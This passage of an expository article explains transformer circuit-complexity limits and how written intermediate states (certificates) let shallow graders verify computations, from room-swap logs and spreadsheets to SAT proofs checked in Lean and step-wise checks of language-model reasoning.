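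This limit looks difficult to extend. Chen and colleagues show that proving a comparable limit for transformers in which every position can see the whole input would bring a breakthrough on threshold circuits, the same obstacle that keeps researchers from separating TC0 and NC1. According to *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), whether the limit holds for plain chains of lookups, in which each step uses only the previous result, also appears to be an open question. Existing proofs for several layers either use the more complicated job or restrict how the model can direct its attention.

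A stronger limit applies to transformers that use the same number of bits per number at every input length. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports a proof that they can solve only problems in AC0. Parity is not in AC0, so none of these transformers can judge every log of light-switch presses correctly.

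## How do written intermediate states make hard checks easy?

If someone writes down who is in which room after every swap, a grader only has to check that each arrangement follows from the one before it, and can do all these checks at once instead of following the swaps in order. The written arrangements are a certificate, meaning extra material that makes a claim easier to check. Such certificates can turn NC1-hard jobs, and even P-complete ones, into shallow checks.

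### Six swaps with one false entry

Alice, Bob, Carl, Dana and Eve start in rooms 1 to 5, in that order. Someone claims that after six swaps the rooms hold Dana, Bob, Carl, Alice and Eve, and supplies the arrangements in the third column as a certificate. The fourth column shows the result of applying each recorded swap to the arrangement written one line above.

| Swap | Rooms in the record | Written arrangement | Correct result of this swap | Link |
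|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E | | |
| 1 | 1 and 3 | C B A D E | C B A D E | passes |
| 2 | 2 and 4 | C D A B E | C D A B E | passes |
| 3 | 3 and 5 | C D E B A | C D E B A | passes |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | D C B E A | D C E B A | fails |
| 5 | 4 and 5 | D C B A E | D C B A E | passes |
| 6 | 2 and 3 | D B C A E | D B C A E | passes |

The grader makes eight checks. One compares the first arrangement with the start given in the record, six test the links, and one compares the last arrangement with the claim. Only link 4 fails, but that is enough to reject the certificate. The claim is also false, because the swaps lead to D E C A B, with Eve in room 2 and Bob in room 5.

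Links 5 and 6 pass even though the arrangements on those lines are wrong, because each link tests only one step. A failed link doesn't by itself prove the claim false. If a second mistake had swapped Bob and Eve again, the final arrangement would have been right even though the certificate was bad.

### Why the local checks are enough

Suppose all eight checks pass. The first arrangement is right because it matches the record. Each later arrangement is right because the one before it is right and the link between them passes. The last arrangement matches the claim, so the claim is true. The grader therefore doesn't have to trust the writer, because if the claim is false, at least one check must fail, whatever the writer put down.

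Each link depends on two arrangements and one swap. With three bits for each name, an arrangement takes 15 bits, and four bits are enough to identify any of the ten possible swaps. That makes 34 bits in total, so a small circuit of fixed size can test a link. For 1,000 swaps, 1,000 copies of that circuit run in parallel, and a single AND gate combines their results with the checks on the start and the end. A longer record needs more copies and a wider AND gate, but no more depth, so the job is in AC0. The entries and arrangements only need matching numbers, so that each copy gets the right ones.

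The rooms problem is still hard. Whoever wrote the certificate had to work through the swaps, and the grader receives that work as part of its input. A model that reasons before giving its verdict can write the states itself, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's result on reasoning tokens.

### Formulas and circuits

The same method works when results branch instead of forming a single chain. The writer gives the truth value of every clause in a policy rule, or the output of every gate in a circuit. The grader compares the inputs with the facts, checks each gate against the written values of its inputs, and compares the final value with the claim. If any values are wrong, the first wrong one in the order of calculation fails its check, because everything it depends on is right.

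A gate that feeds 500 others doesn't make the check harder, because its value appears in the certificate once and all 500 checks can look it up at the same time. Evaluating a circuit is P-complete, but checking it with the gate values written down is in AC0. Checking a spreadsheet of numbers is in TC0, because the arithmetic in each cell needs threshold gates.

The argument depends on the order of calculation. If two cells each copy the other, both can show 7, or both can show 12, and every local check passes. To rule this out, the certificate can number the cells in calculation order, and the grader can check that each formula refers only to lower-numbered cells. Excel's saved calculation chain can supply that order.

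### Formal results on shallow verification

*Designing Checkers for Programs that Run in Parallel* (Rubinfeld, 1996) used the method to check programs' output. If a program returns every running total of a list, one processor per entry can compare neighbouring totals, and the check takes constant time. If the program returns only the last total, the checker can ask it for the total of the first entry, the first two, and so on, and then compare the answers. One could do the same with an untrusted language model by asking for the arrangement after each of the 1,000 swaps. The answers can pass every check only if they are all correct.

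Rubinfeld also gave a constant-time checker for straight-line programs that set each variable once, although evaluating such programs is P-complete. If lines can reassign a variable, that checker sorts the lines to find the latest write, which takes logarithmic time. Constant depth is enough here too if there is a clerk for every pair of lines, as in the ticket log.

This works for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose yes-answers have certificates that a computer can check in polynomial time. As with proofs, the certificate can include the original checker's intermediate results. Beyersdorff and colleagues write these as the states of a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a head that moves along a tape. Only about three symbols near the head can change in one step, so an AC0 circuit can compare each state with the next.

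Beyersdorff and colleagues then asked whether even weaker circuits, called NC0, would be enough. These have constant depth and gates with a fixed number of inputs, so each output bit depends on a fixed number of input bits, and the circuit can't combine 1,000 verdicts with one AND. They therefore reversed the task, so that the circuit receives a certificate and outputs a statement. It must never output a false statement, and every true one must come from some certificate.

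In a version of the rooms problem where each entry can be any rearrangement, the statement is a record that brings everyone back to their first room. The circuit receives a list of arrangements that starts and ends with everyone in their first room, and outputs the rearrangement that leads from each arrangement to the next. This record always brings everyone back, and every such record comes from its own list of intermediate arrangements. A similar circuit for a P-complete problem about circuits laid out on a grid receives a value for every wire and changes any gate that is inconsistent with those values.

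Yet some easy problems, such as checking whether exactly one of n bits is true, have no certificates this local. Suppose each printed bit depends on at most c certificate bits. For any printed bit, some setting of those c bits makes it true, and the other printed bits must then be false, whatever the rest of the certificate contains. At least one in every 2^c certificates therefore produces that particular string. There are n such strings, so n can be at most 2^c, which is impossible for a fixed c once n is large enough. The difficulty of doing a job without a certificate is therefore a poor guide to how local its certificates can be. Krebs, Limaye and colleagues (2013) found in *Small Depth Proof Systems* that a depth proportional to log log n is enough for every problem that a reader with a fixed number of states can solve, including this one.

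In another line of work, on interactive proofs, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it doesn't trust. *Verifying and decoding in constant depth* (Goldwasser, Gutfreund and colleagues, 2007) studies very shallow verifiers for such proofs. Rothblum's 2009 thesis, *Delegating computation reliably*, gives a general way to reduce the verifier's depth to a constant. So a shallow grader can use a conversation as well as a fixed written certificate. The companion paper, *A (De)constructive Approach to Program Checking* (Gutfreund, Healy and colleagues, 2007), describes checkers that are provably shallower than the best program for the function they check.

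### A certificate for each job

| Job | What to write down | What one local check covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chess record | the full position after every half-move | one move |
| Nested rules | the truth value of every clause | one "and", "or" or "not" |
| Spreadsheet | every cell's value and its place in the calculation order | one formula |
| Code | the variables' values after every line, and which object each name refers to | one line |
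| Power modulo m | the remainder after every multiplication | one product and its remainder |
| Proof | the assumptions behind every line | one rule |

Writing down the remainders makes even a modular power with a long exponent a shallow check, because each step takes only one multiplication and one division.

### Length and spacing

A certificate's length is the number of steps times the size of the state. For 1,000 swaps among five people, the certificate contains 5,000 names. A chess position in FEN takes about 60 characters, while a UCI move takes four or five. Computing a power with a 300-digit exponent and modulus takes roughly 1,000 squarings, which alone produce 300,000 digits.

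Writing only what changed often saves most of this. For a swap of rooms 2 and 4, the writer can name the two people who moved and leave out the other three. To check the entry, the grader finds the latest earlier entries for rooms 2 and 4, as in the ticket log. The piece names in long chess notation are a similar short certificate of one letter per move.

We can also write less by recording the state only every k updates. With k = 50, a record of 1,000 swaps needs 20 arrangements, or 100 names, and checking it becomes 20 independent problems of 50 swaps each. Merging solves each problem in six rounds, however long the full record is. k can even grow slowly with the length of the record. If k is a fixed multiple of log n, a segment has only polynomially many possible contents, so a circuit can look up its result in a table. But if k grows like the square root of n, checking a segment is NC1-hard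 again.

k should depend on how many updates the grader can reliably combine. The 27-billion-parameter model that Lee tested without written reasoning usually failed when it had to combine two rearrangements, so it would need the state written down after each one.

Some real certificates are far longer than any game record. A SAT solver searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. When none exist, it can write a certificate, which is a list of clauses that ends in a contradiction, with references to the earlier clauses that each new one follows from. Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, cut such lists into chunks and stored the checker's state (its current list of clauses) at each boundary. A proof in Lean guarantees that if all the chunks pass, the original formula has no solution. This holds even if the stored states come from an untrusted source,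 so a wrong state can only make the check fail.

The chunks are independent, so after an interruption the checker repeats only the unfinished ones. Larger chunks mean fewer stored states but more work to repeat. The size of the state affects how much memory the checker needs. In one certificate of about 500 GB, at most 0.2% of the clauses were in use at any time. Szeider kept the checker's memory below 4 GB by regularly clearing out deleted clauses.

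### Checking only some of the links

One false link can lead to any outcome, even if every other link is correct. After swap 3 in the example, the writer could have written down whichever of the 120 arrangements would lead, through correct links, to the final arrangement they wanted. In Lee's test, the program applied every entry after the one misread entry correctly, but every later state was wrong.

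Sampling is therefore weak protection against a single error. A grader who checks 50 random links out of 1,000 finds a single false link 5% of the time, and has to check 950 to find it 95% of the time. Sampling works better when carelessness has produced many errors. If 60 of the 1,000 links are false, a sample of 50 includes at least one of them about 96% of the time.

A grader with two rival certificates that start the same and end differently needs to check only one swap. The grader compares the arrangements after swap 500, then after swap 750 if they match or swap 250 if they don't, and keeps halving the range. After about ten comparisons, the grader finds a swap where the certificates agree beforehand and differ afterward. Checking that swap shows that at least one certificate is false. If one of the two writers is honest, this settles the claim.

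Jin's notes on an interactive proof for circuits describe another remedy. Checking every gate is sound but slow, and a few random checks will almost always miss a single false gate. In the protocol, the prover encodes each layer of the circuit with an error-correcting code, which spreads one false value over much of the encoded layer, so a few random checks are likely to catch it. In Rothblum's version, the verifier's work grows in proportion to the input and polynomially with the circuit's depth, but only very slowly with its size. An ordinary log of states has no such encoding, so its reader has to check every link.

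### When the link checks make mistakes

The guarantee also depends on the grader judging each link correctly. Suppose a language model misjudges one link in 1,000, independently each time. It will catch a single false link 99.9% of the time but also reject a perfect certificate of 1,000 links about 63% of the time. Rechecking the flagged links, and rejecting the certificate only if a link fails twice, would reduce the false alarms to about 0.1% if the errors are independent.

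Links in informal arguments are harder to judge than swaps. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, had a language model rewrite answers as a chain of states. Each change of state needs a citation, a computation or a fact from the problem to justify it. Separate model calls check these changes, and another compares the first state with the problem text.

On 95 proofs with planted errors, these judges caught 90, while a judge that read each proof as a whole caught 79. Most of the gain came from hidden premises, where the detection rate rose from 62.5% to 90.6%. The rate rose from 90% to 100% for invented citations and did not improve for arithmetic errors or misapplied theorems. This makes sense, because an unstated premise is easy to miss unless every change needs a reason, while a wrong sum is visible in either format.

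In a separate test on 185 expert questions, the system accepted 105 answers, nine of which were wrong. Judges that read whole answers were about as precise when they accepted a similar number. In informal reasoning, then, the fact that every link passed is evidence for the conclusion but falls well short of proof.

Software can check some of the steps. *VeryTrace* (2026) accepts a chain of reasoning only if every step passes. A program checks each calculation by recomputing the result from the values in the previous state, and a language model judges only the steps that need interpretation.

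### Comparing the certificate with the source

A certificate can be internally consistent and still describe the wrong record. Suppose the writer in the six-swap example copies out every swap except swap 4, with the arrangement after each. Each arrangement follows from the one before, and the last is C E D A B, with Carl and Dana in each other's rooms. A grader who takes the swaps from the writer's copy finds nothing wrong. The grader has to take each swap from the original record, check that none is missing, and compare the first arrangement with the original start.

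*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes certificates for an AI agent's actions. Lean checks that each action starts from the state where the previous one ended. In the paper's simplified code, this condition links the actions only to each other, so a user still has to confirm that the first state matches the real system.

Translating the source into a written state can also introduce errors. In Saldivar and Slivinski's example, the first state changes "at most" to "at least", though every later step may be sound. Szeider points out that a solver can correctly refute a formula that doesn't express the intended mathematical question, and therefore recommends a Lean proof that the translation is correct.

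### Replaying the record with software

For many jobs, it is simplest to skip the certificate and have a program replay the record. Replaying 1,000 swaps takes 1,000 small updates, about as much work as checking 1,000 links, and nobody has to write out the states. Toshniwal and colleagues, for example, used the python-chess library wherever their data processing required the rules of chess.

| Software | What it works out | What remains to check |
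|---|---|---|
| Chess library | every position and whether each move is legal | whether the players made these moves |
| Test suite | the program's behavior in the tests | other inputs, and values that no test depends on |
| Calculation engine | every cell | whether the formulas and inputs are the right ones |
| Proof checker | every formal step and its assumptions | whether the formal statement means what the author intended |

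Replay requires a record that a program can read, so it can't be used on a proof written in ordinary prose. Written states are more useful in such cases, because a person or a model can check a doubtful step without reconstructing everything before it.

Certificates are also worth keeping when finding an answer takes far more work than checking it. An earlier team proved a result about the empty-hexagon problem, which asks how many points in the plane guarantee an empty convex hexagon. They stored none of the solver's certificates, so, as Szeider notes, a sceptical reader has to repeat the whole computation. Szeider solved the problem again and checked 174 TB of certificates as the solver produced them. The result is a theorem in Lean, but Szeider didn't store the certificates either, so rechecking them still requires running the solver again.

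Both methods rely on software. Szeider's tool relies on Lean's compiler, which nobody has formally verified. On a 276 MB certificate, the tool also took about 15 times as much processor time as the fastest verified checker in the comparison. But it produces a theorem about the exact formula it checked, and other Lean proofs can use that theorem directly.
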